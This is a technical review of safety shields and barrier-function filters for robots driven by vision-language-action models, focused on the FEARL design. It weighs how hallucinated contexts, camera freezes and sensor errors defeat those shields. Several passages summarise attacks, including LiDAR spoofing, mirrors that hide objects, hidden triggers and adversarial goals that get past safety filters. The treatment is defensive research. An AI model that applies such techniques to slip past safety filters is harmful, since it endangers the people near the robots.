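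The conflict also limits how much of the sensor space any tool can certify, because no network can satisfy rules that forbid every action. If one short ray is enough to trigger a rule, and all combinations of readings count equally, the rules forbid every action in about 8.5% of the indoor sensor space. No safety module could then be certified for more than about 91.5% of it. The SmolVLA version reached 91.2%, which would be close to that maximum, though this may be a coincidence. If a rule applies only when all its listed rays are short, the rules forbid every action in only about 0.002% of the space.

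FEARL's other two sets of rules always permit at least one action. In a corner of Playground, the disc can still make two of its four moves. Outdoors, the robot may always turn. But the outdoor rules also let the robot walk into a wall at an angle of 46 degrees. Rules must therefore both permit an action at all times and ensure that the permitted actions don't lead to collisions.

### Sets the robot never has to leave

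Control engineers combine these two requirements in the idea of an invariant set. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. A set K of states is control invariant if

for every s ∈ K, there is an action a such that f(s, a) ∈ K.

If K contains no collisions, a robot that starts in K and always chooses such an action will never collide. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes control invariance, which requires only that some controller can keep the robot in the set, from forward invariance, which requires that the robot stays there under one particular controller.

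The set of all collision-free states is usually not invariant, as Crenshaw's example of the car heading for a wall shows. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs v²/(2b) = 0.5 metres to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking rate. If it is heading for a wall 0.4 metres away, it has not yet collided but can no longer stop in time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines safety by whether the robot can satisfy its constraints at all future times. *SafeSpace* (2026) also notes that the constraints people write for a task generally don't describe an invariant set, so engineers have to find a smaller set inside them that is invariant.

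Invariance matters because a large model can hallucinate many times in a row. FEARL's safety rule covers every context at a single step, but a series of false contexts could still lead the robot, through permitted actions, to a state with no safe action left. If a filter accepts only actions that keep the robot in K, the robot stays in K for every sequence of contexts.

For a robot with a simple state, a computer can find K by working backwards. It marks every collision, then keeps marking states from which every action leads to a marked state, until there are no more to mark. The unmarked states form the largest safe invariant set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies this idea to continuous movement, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. FEARL's outdoor robot has only a position and a heading, so the calculation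 should be easy if the walking policy completes its movements, as Corsi and colleagues assume. The calculation is harder for the indoor robot, because 11 distances don't determine what its sensors will read after the next step.

### Rules that always have an answer

Some of FEARL's own authors had already addressed the problem of missing actions. In their 2024 work on shields, Kim and colleagues required that, before deployment, a solver prove

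for every sensor state s, there is an action a that satisfies all the rules.

Logicians call such rules realizable, which is a stronger property than satisfiable. Rules are satisfiable if some action obeys them in at least one situation. FEARL's indoor rules are satisfiable but not realizable, and Corsi and colleagues don't report a realizability check.

Kim and colleagues' robot could choose any distance and turning angle up to a maximum, including zero. It turned first and then moved in a straight line. Their rules blocked a turn if an obstacle lay within the area the robot's body would sweep, and limited each forward movement to the free distance ahead. Standing still therefore satisfied all the collision rules. But another rule barred the robot from repeating a recent action in the same place, so it couldn't stand still forever.

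Testing did not reliably find such conflicts. When the shield stored 100 steps and counted even roughly similar actions as repeats, it ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 episodes. With a much finer comparison, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the solver showed that it still could.

The proof assumes that the robot's current position and action exactly determine its next position. The modeled robot has no momentum, so it needs no braking distance. The collision rules also check the next position against current distances, so they don't cover a person who steps closer during the movement. These assumptions are reasonable for a slow indoor robot among furniture but poor for a fast or heavy one among people.

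The simplest repair to FEARL would be to add a "stop" action that no rule forbids. The robot would then always have an allowed action, but it might stay at the wall indefinitely, because its distances would not change while it was stopped. A "reverse" action would let it escape, but the safety module would need to know the distance to obstacles behind the robot to use it safely. Engineers could also prevent the head-on case by raising the limit in rule 3 from 20 to about 24 centimetres, so that the robot stops driving forward while it can still turn, but they would still have to check every other combination of obstacles.

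### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes a safe set with a single number, b(x), which is zero or more when the state x is safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) sets out a standard way to build a filter from it. In the step-by-step version that Schoellig and colleagues give, an action u must satisfy

b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)),

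where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. If α(r) = γr, with γ between 0 and 1, b can lose at most a fraction γ of its value in one step, so it can't become negative. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 metres from a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, b = d − 0.2 and γ = 0.5. At d = 0.6, b is 0.4, so the next step can cover at most 0.2 metres towards the wall. If the large model misclassifies the wall as open floor and commands a step of 0.25 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.2. The next two steps can cover at most 0.1 and 0.05 metres. The robot gets closer to the limit with each step but never crosses it, even if the model keeps making the same mistake.

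This example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. Now let it arrive at d = 0.6 moving at 1 metre per second, with the same weak brakes as before. Even under full braking, it travels about 0.22 metres in the next quarter of a second. The inequality allows only 0.2, so it has no solution. A better function subtracts the stopping distance:

b = d − 0.2 − v²/2.

The value of b is now −0.1, which correctly shows that the robot was already going too fast. At that speed, it should have been at least 0.7 metres from the wall. Full braking keeps this b constant until the robot stops, so a robot that starts in the safe set always has an acceptable command.

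Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a barrier inequality may have no solution. In "intrinsic" infeasibility, the safe set isn't control invariant, so no other function for the same set can help. In "representational" infeasibility, the set is control invariant but the engineer has chosen an unsuitable b or α. In one of their examples, halving a constant in α makes the inequality impossible to satisfy at some safe states. A plausible barrier function therefore provides no guarantee until someone checks it against the robot's dynamics and actuator limits.

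Without that check, the guarantee depends on what the filter does when it finds no safe action. *FAITH* (2026) points out that a rule for choosing the closest safe action doesn't identify the least harmful one when no action is safe. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses an emergency stop. When the filter that Agarwal and Raghunathan built for a robot arm can't find a safe command, it carries out the policy's original action, which leaves the arm unprotected. Stopping is usually better for an indoor robot, but *PC-Diffuser* (2026) notes that emergency braking can be dangerous in dense traffic.

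### Keeping an escape plan ready

Schoellig and colleagues describe another approach, model predictive shielding, which applies the switching test from Simplex to each proposed action. The shield simulates that action followed by a fixed backup policy, such as full braking. If the simulation stays safe, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy.

Suppose the same robot is moving at 1 metre per second, 80 centimetres from a wall, and the policy proposes keeping that speed for another quarter of a second. This would leave 55 centimetres, and the robot needs 50 to stop, so the shield accepts. The policy then proposes the same action. That would leave only 30 centimetres, so the shield brakes and the robot stops 5 centimetres from the wall. The method works because the shield accepts an action only when a safe plan will still be available after it. The shield doesn't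 have to calculate the whole invariant set in advance.

A predictive safety filter is more flexible because it searches for an escape path instead of testing one fixed policy. The path must end in a small set of states where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) applies a similar idea to barrier functions. It counts a state as safe if a backup controller can bring the robot from there to a known safe set without breaking a constraint. This ensures that the filter can find a safe command within the actuators' limits.

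All these methods need an accurate model of how the robot moves and brakes. A shield that overestimates the robot's braking would accept actions from which the robot can't recover. When obstacles move, a stopping place that is empty now may be occupied by the time the robot arrives. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) therefore compares each point on the backup path with where the obstacles will be when the robot reaches it. It also requires a safe way to continue after the path ends.

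### Choosing actions that leave a future

A robot that brakes in time may still be unable to finish its job. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call an action a "safe dead end" if it passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy no chance of completing the task safely. They propose judging actions by the futures that follow. In its simplest form, their ideal score is

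π(a) · Z(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the VLA assigns to action a, and Z(a) is the probability that the same VLA will go on to complete the task safely after taking it. Suppose the VLA gives one action a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, but their chances of safe completion are 0.1 and 0.9. The scores are 0.08 and 0.18, so the robot should take the action that the VLA considered less likely. A dead end scores zero.

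Unlike an invariant set, Z(a) depends on what this particular policy would do next, so an action can score zero even if a better controller could still finish safely.

Calculating Z(a) exactly would require simulating many possible futures at every step. The practical version, VICS-G, instead estimates an action's prospects from recent events, such as failed movements. It reconsiders the VLA's choice only when certain warning signs appear, such as the repetition of an action that has just failed. It then compares that choice with up to 12 of the VLA's most likely actions. VICS-G therefore can't guarantee that the robot avoids dead ends. If the VLA chooses an action that leads to one and no warning sign appears, the robot takes that action.

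Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G on three kinds of simulated household task, each with two versions of a VLA. VICS-G lowered the VLA's average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and never lowered its success rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. The largest reduction was in a search for objects, where the cost fell from 7.97 to 3.39 per episode and success fell from 78.0% to 75.5%. A comparison method based only on immediate safety lowered the cost to 0.93, but succeeded in just 67.5% of episodes. These improvements are useful, but VICS-G is still far from a safety guarantee, since it averaged nearly eight violations per episode in the hardest setting.

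It is unclear how much of the gain comes from looking at the future. Nguyen and colleagues compared VICS-G with and without its future-related term. The term reduced the average cost in four of the six settings, but in the object search with the less safety-trained VLA, it raised the cost and lowered success by three percentage points. They also tried real lookahead, simulating four futures for each of up to three actions, at no more than one decision per episode. Safe successes rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, or by four episodes out of 172, which could easily be chance.

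VICS-G also received safety costs and target distances from the simulator. A physical robot would have to get these from its own perception. The score still includes the VLA's confidence in each action, so a confidently wrong VLA can influence whether the chosen action is safe. With a barrier filter, it can influence only which of the safe actions the robot takes.

### What filters for VLAs have achieved

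Early barrier filters for VLAs protected only the end of the robot's arm. A robot could keep its gripper clear of a glass and still knock the glass over with its forearm or with a box it was carrying. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended the protection to the whole arm and any object in its grip.

VLPSA builds its barrier function from a three-dimensional map of occupied space. It sets the function to zero on the surface of every obstacle, then solves Poisson's equation to make it smooth and positive in free space. The filter applies the barrier inequality at hundreds of points on the arm, and the map makes every obstacle slightly larger to cover the gaps between these points. When the robot picks up an object, the filter adds points around it, as if it were part of the arm.

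Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter with the VLA π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with added obstacles. They compared it with AEGIS, an earlier filter that protects only the end of the arm. They ran each method for 1,600 episodes.

| Filter | No collision | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
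| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS, mostly because it protected the held object. But it completed fewer tasks, so the two filters had similar rates of success without a collision. In some failures, VLPSA pushed the arm off its path and the VLA then reached for the wrong object. The filter blocked contact with that object but couldn't correct the VLA's choice.

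Collisions still occurred in 8.8% of episodes, which shows how much the guarantee depends on its assumptions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and errors in how the simulator handled contact. The filter also assumes that the arm accurately follows the requested joint speeds. If the obstacles are still, zero speed always satisfies the barrier inequalities, so the arm can stop. A moving obstacle may require the arm to get out of the way, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a fast one could require more speed than the motors can deliver. Two obstacles closing in from opposite sides could make the inequalities impossible to satisfy at any speed, much like FEARL's conflicting rules.

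On a physical arm, VLPSA updated its map 40 times a second and filtered commands 150 times a second. The robot twice moved a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and the barrier value stayed positive throughout. This shows the method can run fast enough on real equipment, but one demonstration can't establish a collision rate.

Agarwal and Raghunathan measured moving hazards more systematically, and in most of their simulated conditions the objects moved at 5 centimetres per second. Their filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The barrier inequality doesn't include the hazard's speed, so it treats the object as stationary between position updates. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the reduction as an experimental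 result, not a guarantee.

Filters can also leave a robot stuck beside an obstacle, because the safe action closest to the VLA's proposal often points back toward the blocked path. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that plans a route to the left and one to the right when the VLA's next few actions lead into an obstacle. Each route has a point where the robot leaves its path, a point beyond the obstacle and a point where it rejoins the path. The filter then favors safe actions that follow the better route, without relaxing the barrier inequality.

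Compared with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, route guidance raised the share of collision-free episodes from 64.7% to 69.1%, and the share that also succeeded from 47.2% to 49.7%. The percentages imply 320 episodes per method, so the second gain amounts to eight episodes and could easily be chance. Collision-free episodes rose from 56% to 76% on tasks that differed in which object the robot had to handle, but success without a collision fell from 74% to 68% on tasks that differed in the goal.

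Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes with route guidance, even though the method treats the barrier inequality as a hard constraint. The constraint applies to simplified models of the obstacle and the robot, so the real arm can collide even when the modelled arm stays safe.

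## What a hallucinated context can still change

A false context can't make the robot hit anything if the sensors are accurate, a shield checks every action, and the rules prevent every collision while always leaving an action open. It still influences which permitted action the robot takes. On open floor, FEARL's indoor rules permit all three actions, so for most of a journey the context affects the route as much as it would without rules.

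In Soh and Lim's terms, the rules prevent action hallucinations that involve obstacles. The rules can still permit every step of a plan hallucination, because that term also covers plans that never reach the goal.

### One robot with one wrong number

In the custom indoor version of FEARL, the robot's heading is one of the 12 numbers in the context. Suppose the robot has to cross 1.5 metres of open floor to the red region, and the perception module gets everything right except the heading, which is off by a constant angle φ. Suppose also that the safety module turns the robot until the goal is straight ahead according to the context, then drives it forward.

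The robot then always travels at an angle φ to the true direction of the goal, and its distance r from the goal changes at the rate

dr/dt = −v cos φ,

where v is its speed, about 0.25 metres per second. For errors below 90 degrees, the route is 1/cos φ times as long as it should be.

| Heading error | Route | Length | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Straight to the goal | 1.5 m | 6 s |
| 60° | Spiral inward | 3 m | 12 s |
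| 85° | Spiral inward | 17 m | 69 s |
| 90° | Circle around the goal | Never arrives | Never arrives |
| 120° | Spiral outward to a wall | Never arrives | Never arrives |

A real robot would take a more jagged path and move more slowly, because it stops to turn. But the pattern would be similar. Quite large errors would have little effect, until a few more degrees made the run fail.

The rules have no effect on the robot that circles its goal, because nothing is near it. It could complete about three laps before its two minutes ran out. If it were taking an inhaler to someone short of breath, the delay would harm that person, and the distance rules don't limit delay.

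With an error of 120 degrees, the robot eventually reaches a wall and the rules forbid Forward. It turns away, but according to the context the goal is now off to one side, so it turns back to the wall and tries again. If each attempt takes ten steps, it can approach the wall 50 times in one run. With perfect rules and sensors, all 50 approaches are harmless. If one approach in 1,000 went wrong, because of a slipping wheel or a late reading, the chance of at least one accident would be about 5%. If the obstacle were a person sitting on the floor, the robot could keep driving up to them and turning away without breaking any rule.

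A wrong target is harder to notice than a wrong heading. If the language model indicates the blue region instead of the red one, the robot takes a direct route there and keeps clear of every wall. The shield has no unsafe action to replace, and the logs look like those of a successful run. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by a start-up founder, calls this kind of error a silent failure because the robot keeps operating normally on a false picture of the world. FEARL's indoor robot also has no stop action, and its training runs ended when it reached the right goal, so its behaviour after reaching the wrong one is hard to predict.

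### The tracker incident

The tracker fault that Corsi and colleagues saw on the physical robot resembles the wrong-heading example. The robot misjudged its position but still avoided obstacles. This was a tracking error, not a hallucination, since no foundation model produced the false position. The safety module would treat the same wrong number from an image model no differently. But a hallucination may depend on what is in the scene. An image model might misread the picture because an unfamiliar object is standing in the robot's way, and one tracker fault is little evidence about that case.

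Corsi and colleagues don't report how large the error was, how long it lasted or how often the shield replaced an action. They attribute the physical robot's lower success rate mainly to tracker drift and imprecise movement, so bad position data may have made the shielded robot fail several tasks without doing any physical damage.

Their account also suggests some real misreadings by the language model. When people reworded the instructions, the model identified the correct region "in the majority of trials". In the remaining trials, it presumably gave the safety module a false target, which is the kind of context the rules have to tolerate. Corsi and colleagues don't say how many such trials there were or what the robot did in them.

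### How often large models go to the wrong place

Nobody appears to have measured how often FEARL's perception modules send a false context. The nearest evidence comes from simulated navigation, in which a model follows written directions through an unfamiliar building. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had one camera view and chose when to look, turn, step forward and stop. A run succeeded if the model stopped within three metres of the goal. At the highest reasoning setting, it succeeded in 81.3% of 300 runs, three for each of 100 tasks. The best earlier system had reached 72.1%, on a larger set of tasks.

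The model usually failed by stopping in the wrong place rather than getting stuck. The published counts imply that 47 to 50 of the 56 failed runs ended this way. In one, the directions mentioned a fireplace and two white sofas. The model saw a fireplace and some pale seating and reported that it had arrived when it was 14.5 metres from the goal.

An agent that stops in the wrong place doesn't always have a false belief about where it is. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) covers a similar experiment, and its failure log includes some agents that stopped while hedging about whether they had arrived. Dai and colleagues' results are still a good reason to be cautious about relying on a strong model to identify its location.

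Across six attempts at two reasoning settings, 62 tasks always succeeded, 30 sometimes did and 8 never did. A second, independent interpretation of the scene might therefore expose many errors, but it would miss those the model makes every time.

Agents also stall and loop. GPT-6 Astra once ordered eight forward steps that left its view unchanged, and later ran out of moves 35.4 metres from the goal. In *ScoutNav* (2026), an agent searching for a hallway reversed direction four times in a row and travelled 61.6 metres on a 13.9-metre route. An agent in *VLN-MME* (2025) reached the right area, then got stuck in a loop on a staircase. Researchers picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how common such failures are.

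How long a false belief lasts matters as much as how often one occurs. *Verify then Steer* (2026) describes "progress hallucination", in which an agent moves on to later parts of its directions without getting closer to the goal. The proposed explanation is that the agent treats what it sees off the route as evidence of progress. Discarding some of its older images helped it attend to the earlier instructions again. In *SpaceVLN* (2026), a misidentified landmark can enter the agent's memory, shift its estimate of its position and lead it to the wrong object.

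Robot arms that start acting on a hallucination don't always carry out the full sequence of actions. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, OpenVLA closed its gripper on empty air in 70% of runs, moved the empty gripper towards the destination in 38%, and opened it there in 16%. The figures for π0.5 were 39%, 7.6% and 1.9%.

### Instructions that don't fit the room

Sometimes the instruction is impossible, and the right response is to do nothing. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models a household task and a written list of the objects in the room, then asked for a formal goal that a planner could use. In some of their 2,574 altered prompts, they replaced the room's contents with unrelated objects. In one simulated home environment, this raised the share of objects in GPT-4o's goals that weren't in the room from 1.0% to 36.8%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did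 best, the share rose from zero to 6.0%.

Those models are old, and current ones may well do better. But the rates also leave out a failure that matters for robots. One model had to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that didn't have one, so it set the goal of turning on the shower. In another case, the model noted that there was no cat to pick up and chose some clothes instead. Both goals used only objects that existed, so neither counted as a hallucination, and a rule about distances would allow both.

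FEARL's hand-designed context has no obvious way to express that a target is missing. If someone asks for a fourth region when only three exist, the context may point to one of those three. *VLN-NF* (2026) notes that standard navigation agents also lack a "not found" option, and that adding one can make an agent give up too early.

### When the picture is missing or out of date

A camera fault can also give a model a false picture of the scene. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T, on simulated tabletop tasks with one camera facing the scene and another on the robot's wrist. They blacked out or froze one camera's image and left the other camera working. The table gives results for π0.5 when the wrist camera failed from the start, with 150 runs per condition.

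| | Normal | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Steps touching an object other than the target | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Runs that moved such an object more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Runs with sustained force above 100 newtons | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Runs that exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

A frozen picture did much more physical damage than a black one, even though both ruined most runs. With a frozen wrist camera, the commands almost matched normal ones for the first second. By about three seconds, their direction was essentially unrelated to that of normal commands, because the arm had moved while the picture stayed the same.

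Suh and colleagues repeated part of the test on a physical arm, with ten trials per condition. π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, nine with a black scene camera and five with a frozen one. It failed every trial in which the wrist camera was black or frozen. Two of the nine successful runs with a black scene camera involved unintended contact, a safety problem that the success rate alone would not have shown.

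These arms had no shield, and a shield could have blocked some of the damage. It could enforce a limit on joint speed regardless of what the cameras show, because that needs only readings from the joints. Dropped objects are harder to prevent, because the robot has to open its gripper in almost every task and a rule can't simply forbid that. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of runs without readings of the robot's position and in 4.0% with them.

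Making the robot more capable doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced the black scene image with an average of normal image features, π0.5's success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which it disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%.

Frozen images would affect FEARL's simulated indoor robot differently. A frozen overhead picture produces a frozen context, and the safety module has no memory, so only the changing distances can alter its choice. If the picture froze while the robot was turning, the robot might spin on the spot until time ran out. If it froze while the robot was driving, the robot might continue to a wall, turn until the way was clear and set off again. These predictions follow from the design, but Corsi and colleagues don't report testing them.

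### The missing worst-case test

Corsi and colleagues report no tests with deliberately corrupted or worst-case contexts. In their simulations, the contexts came from trained perception modules working under ordinary conditions. Suh and colleagues corrupted the pictures but didn't use a shield. An experiment with both corrupted pictures and a shield would test FEARL's central claim much more directly.

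The simplest version would disconnect the perception module and send the safety module the same chosen context z at every step. Let V(z) be the share of runs, from random starting positions, that end in a collision or an exit from the arena. The experimenters would search for the z that maximizes V(z), with every coordinate between −1 and 1, then test it from fresh starting positions because its high V(z) in the search might have been due to chance. A harder version would choose a new context at each step after seeing the distances, because FEARL's rule also covers changing contexts.

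Each search should run under three conditions, because a violation would mean something different in each.

| Condition | What a violation would reveal |
|---|---|
| No shield | The safety module alone can't cope with that context |
| FEARL's selective shield | The certificate missed an unsafe region, or the rules have a gap |
| Always-on shield | The rules, or the shield's response when they permit no action, are inadequate |

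Without a shield, the worst context would probably cause far more violations than the 1.3% and 2.7% that the two indoor versions produced with their usual contexts. Comparing the two shields would be more interesting. If the selective one allowed more violations, the difference would measure how much skipping checks reduces safety. Ordinary and random contexts would be useful baselines, and the experimenters should also record wrong destinations, time spent beside obstacles and runs that never finish.

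One objection is that the worst context might be one that no real image could produce. A second search, over altered images and instructions with the perception module connected, would address this and be more relevant to deliberate attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to make robots misperceive the world, including physical changes to road signs and hidden triggers in a trained model. Attackers look for the contexts that do the most harm, so an average over ordinary runs is a poor guide to what they could achieve.

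No one appears to have published this experiment for a split policy. In a related paper, *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for legitimate goals that lead a humanoid robot into a collision despite its safety filter, and found some both in simulation and on a physical robot. This suggests a risk for FEARL, because a false context can give a robot a goal that nobody chose.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports a milder test, in which researchers put a safety filter on a policy they had deliberately undertrained in handling a bag of sweets. The filter had to prevent the resulting failures, but nobody searched for the policy's worst possible commands. In the closest test from FEARL's own group, Kim and colleagues shielded a navigation policy that had lost its rangefinder readings.

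## When the safety sensors are wrong

The collision shield in that test could protect a policy that had no rangefinder readings because the shield still had them. FEARL also depends on its safety sensors, because its rules take the safety-sensor state s as given.

A robot has only a measurement ŝ of its true state s. Verification shows that the safety module avoids the unsafe actions in a dangerous region if ŝ lies in that region, but people want this guarantee for s. The verified guarantee doesn't apply when s is in the dangerous region and ŝ isn't, for example when a robot is 15 centimetres from a glass door and the rangefinder reads three metres. The safety module may then drive forward without breaking any proved rule, and a shield that uses the same reading won't block it.

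Corsi and colleagues say the physical robot's guarantees survive "as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated". That condition is too weak. Even a perfectly calibrated laser sensor can fail to detect glass, because the beam passes through it.

### From 1,080 readings to 11

The physical robot's laser rangefinder, or LiDAR, measures 1,080 distances in a single horizontal plane, up to 12 metres away. It can't measure a table top above that plane or a shoe below it. Software then reduces the readings to the 11 distances that the safety module and the shield use:

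1. For each of the 11 directions, it averages the valid readings from the nearest beam and typically two beams on either side.
2. It averages the results over the most recent valid scans, typically three to five of them, at about ten scans a second.
3. If a direction has no valid reading after the first step, it enters 3.0 metres.
4. It shortens any distance above 3.0 metres to 3.0.

The averaging keeps the robot from stopping unnecessarily when a rangefinder loses a beam or picks up a stray reflection. But the third step replaces a lost reading with 3.0, the same value as open floor. Corsi and colleagues argue that the robot needs no new verification as long as its processed readings stay within the range they verified, but a made-up 3.0 is always within that range.

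The substitution could also undermine the averaging. The published description suggests that the software enters the 3.0 before it averages over time. If so, one lost reading can hide an obstacle that the other scans measured correctly. Suppose something stands 15 centimetres ahead and one scan in five misses it. The average is

(4 × 0.15 + 3.0) / 5 = 0.72 metres,

which is far above the 0.2-metre limit in FEARL's indoor rules. Even an obstacle at zero distance would come out at 0.6 metres. The rule would stay off until the bad scan left the window, about half a second later. If the software enters the 3.0 only after averaging over time, a single lost reading does no such harm. Corsi and colleagues don't say which version the robot used.

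If the rangefinder stalls and no new valid scans arrive, the robot keeps moving while its "most recent" scans grow old. The description includes no time limit after which the robot should stop.

### A person walking towards the robot

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.4 to 0.7 metres during the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds that the average spans. The averaged distance therefore trails behind the true one:

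| True distance | Average of 3 scans | Average of 5 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 m | 0.62 m | 0.76 m |
| 0.34 m | 0.48 m | 0.62 m |
| 0.20 m | 0.34 m | 0.48 m |
| 0.06 m | 0.20 m | 0.34 m |

With readings averaged over three scans, the rule against driving forward starts to apply when the person is 6 centimetres away. With five, the person reaches the rangefinder before the rule applies. Removing the average wouldn't fully solve this, because the simulated robot makes a decision every quarter of a second, and the person covers 35 centimetres in that time.

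These figures follow from the published settings. Corsi and colleagues report no tests with people walking about. The consequences would probably be mild with their robot, which moves at only about 25 centimetres per second, but worse with a heavy robot at walking speed.

Stationary obstacles cause less trouble. At the simulated speed, the average lags by 2.5 to 5 centimetres, so the robot could begin a 6-centimetre step when it is really 15 centimetres from a wall and finish it 9 centimetres away.

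An always-on shield could fix the problem without changing the safety module or its certificate. The module would keep using the smoothed distances, while the shield would use the shortest raw reading in each sector from the latest scan and treat a lost reading as an obstacle. The robot would stop unnecessarily more often, particularly in large halls, where a beam may return nothing because the far wall is out of range. That difficulty wouldn't have arisen in FEARL's test area, because its diagonal was only about 3.1 metres. If walls enclosed it, almost every reading of 3.0 metres would have meant a lost return.

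### When the safety state is a position

Playground and the outdoor task use the robot's position as the safety-sensor state. In simulation the position is exact, but a real robot would have to estimate it, and the rules would use that estimate, including any error. The outdoor rules apply only within two metres of a wall. If the robot is half a metre from the wall but estimates the distance at two and a half metres, none of the ten rules applies and it may walk into the wall. The tracker fault on the indoor robot caused no collision because the indoor rules use measured distances, but a similar fault outdoors would stop the rules from applying.

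Errors of two metres are realistic. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, tested a real Unitree GO2, the robot that FEARL simulates outdoors. The robot estimated its position from its own motion sensors and underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%. At that rate, a straight walk of about 11 metres would use up the two-metre margin, and FEARL's outdoor arena is 16 metres across. This drift tends to grow unless an outside source regularly corrects it. Grover and colleagues count the gradual decay of position estimates, calibration and clock synchronisation among the eight main barriers to running foundation models on robots.

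Attackers can cause larger errors. In real-world experiments, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser signals to shift a vehicle's estimated position by at least 4.2 metres in three popular localisation algorithms. That is over twice FEARL's outdoor margin.

Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of attack on robots run by foundation models. Of the 58 attacks that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, only four directly targeted the robot's record of its surroundings, position or joints. Liu and colleagues warn that such counts measure research interest, not danger, and add that a planner can follow its instructions and still produce the wrong plan if someone has forged the facts it works from. A verified safety module has the same weakness, because it can apply every rule correctly to the wrong location.

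### Glass, mirrors and false signals

Glass is the most common reason a laser misses an obstacle. According to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), lasers detect glass reliably only in favourable conditions, such as a short distance and a beam that hits the glass almost at a right angle. This is a problem for FEARL's indoor rules. When the robot faces a glass wall, its middle ray meets the glass at a right angle, but the rays on either side are 18 degrees off. If only the middle ray returns a signal, the other two read 3.0 metres, and the third rule doesn't apply unless one short distance is enough to trigger it.

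Cameras can have trouble with clean glass too, so the large model and the rangefinder may be wrong about the same door at the same time. Nothing in FEARL's design covers both errors together, and an engineer can't multiply the two error rates unless the errors are unrelated. If the model and the rangefinder each missed one obstacle in a thousand, multiplying would give a joint rate of one in a million, but the actual rate could be close to one in a thousand if glass caused most of the misses in both.

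Combining the two kinds of sensor helps. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used camera images and laser readings together to add missing panes of glass to a robot's map. Over 2.1 kilometres of driving in nine building-scale scenes, the version with a panoramic camera recovered 85% of the glass and missed the other 15%. The system also has to avoid drawing glass across open passages. Using this method in a design like FEARL would make camera images part of the safety check again.

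An attacker can make ordinary objects disappear as well. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for LiDAR attacks, models one that fires rapid laser pulses only while the sensor is scanning the target. The pulses disrupt the true returns, so the sensor doesn't record the object. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirrors alone can hide a real object or create a false one. FEARL's software would make these attacks easier because it automatically treats a lost return as three metres of free space.

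*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, traces how a hidden object can lead to a missed detection, then a planning error, then a collision. One condition is that the vehicle gives more weight to its LiDAR than to its other sensors. FEARL's indoor task meets this condition because its safety rules use only the LiDAR.

### Proving what a sensor can detect

FEARL assumes its distances are correct. *Perception Simplex* instead works out which obstacles a laser-based detector must find, and limits the vehicle's speed accordingly. Bansal and colleagues developed it for self-driving cars after looking at fatal crashes. In three of the four with public investigation reports, the car failed to detect the obstacle, and in the fourth it disregarded a pedestrian whose classification kept changing. The safety layer therefore checks only whether something solid is in the way,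 without trying to identify it, and brakes if the main system has missed it and a collision is possible.

The detector is a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering. A car's LiDAR has many lasers stacked at different angles, so each column of readings runs from the nearby ground upwards. The algorithm calculates the slope between each pair of neighbouring points in a column. The slope is zero on flat ground and 90 degrees on a vertical surface. When it jumps by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

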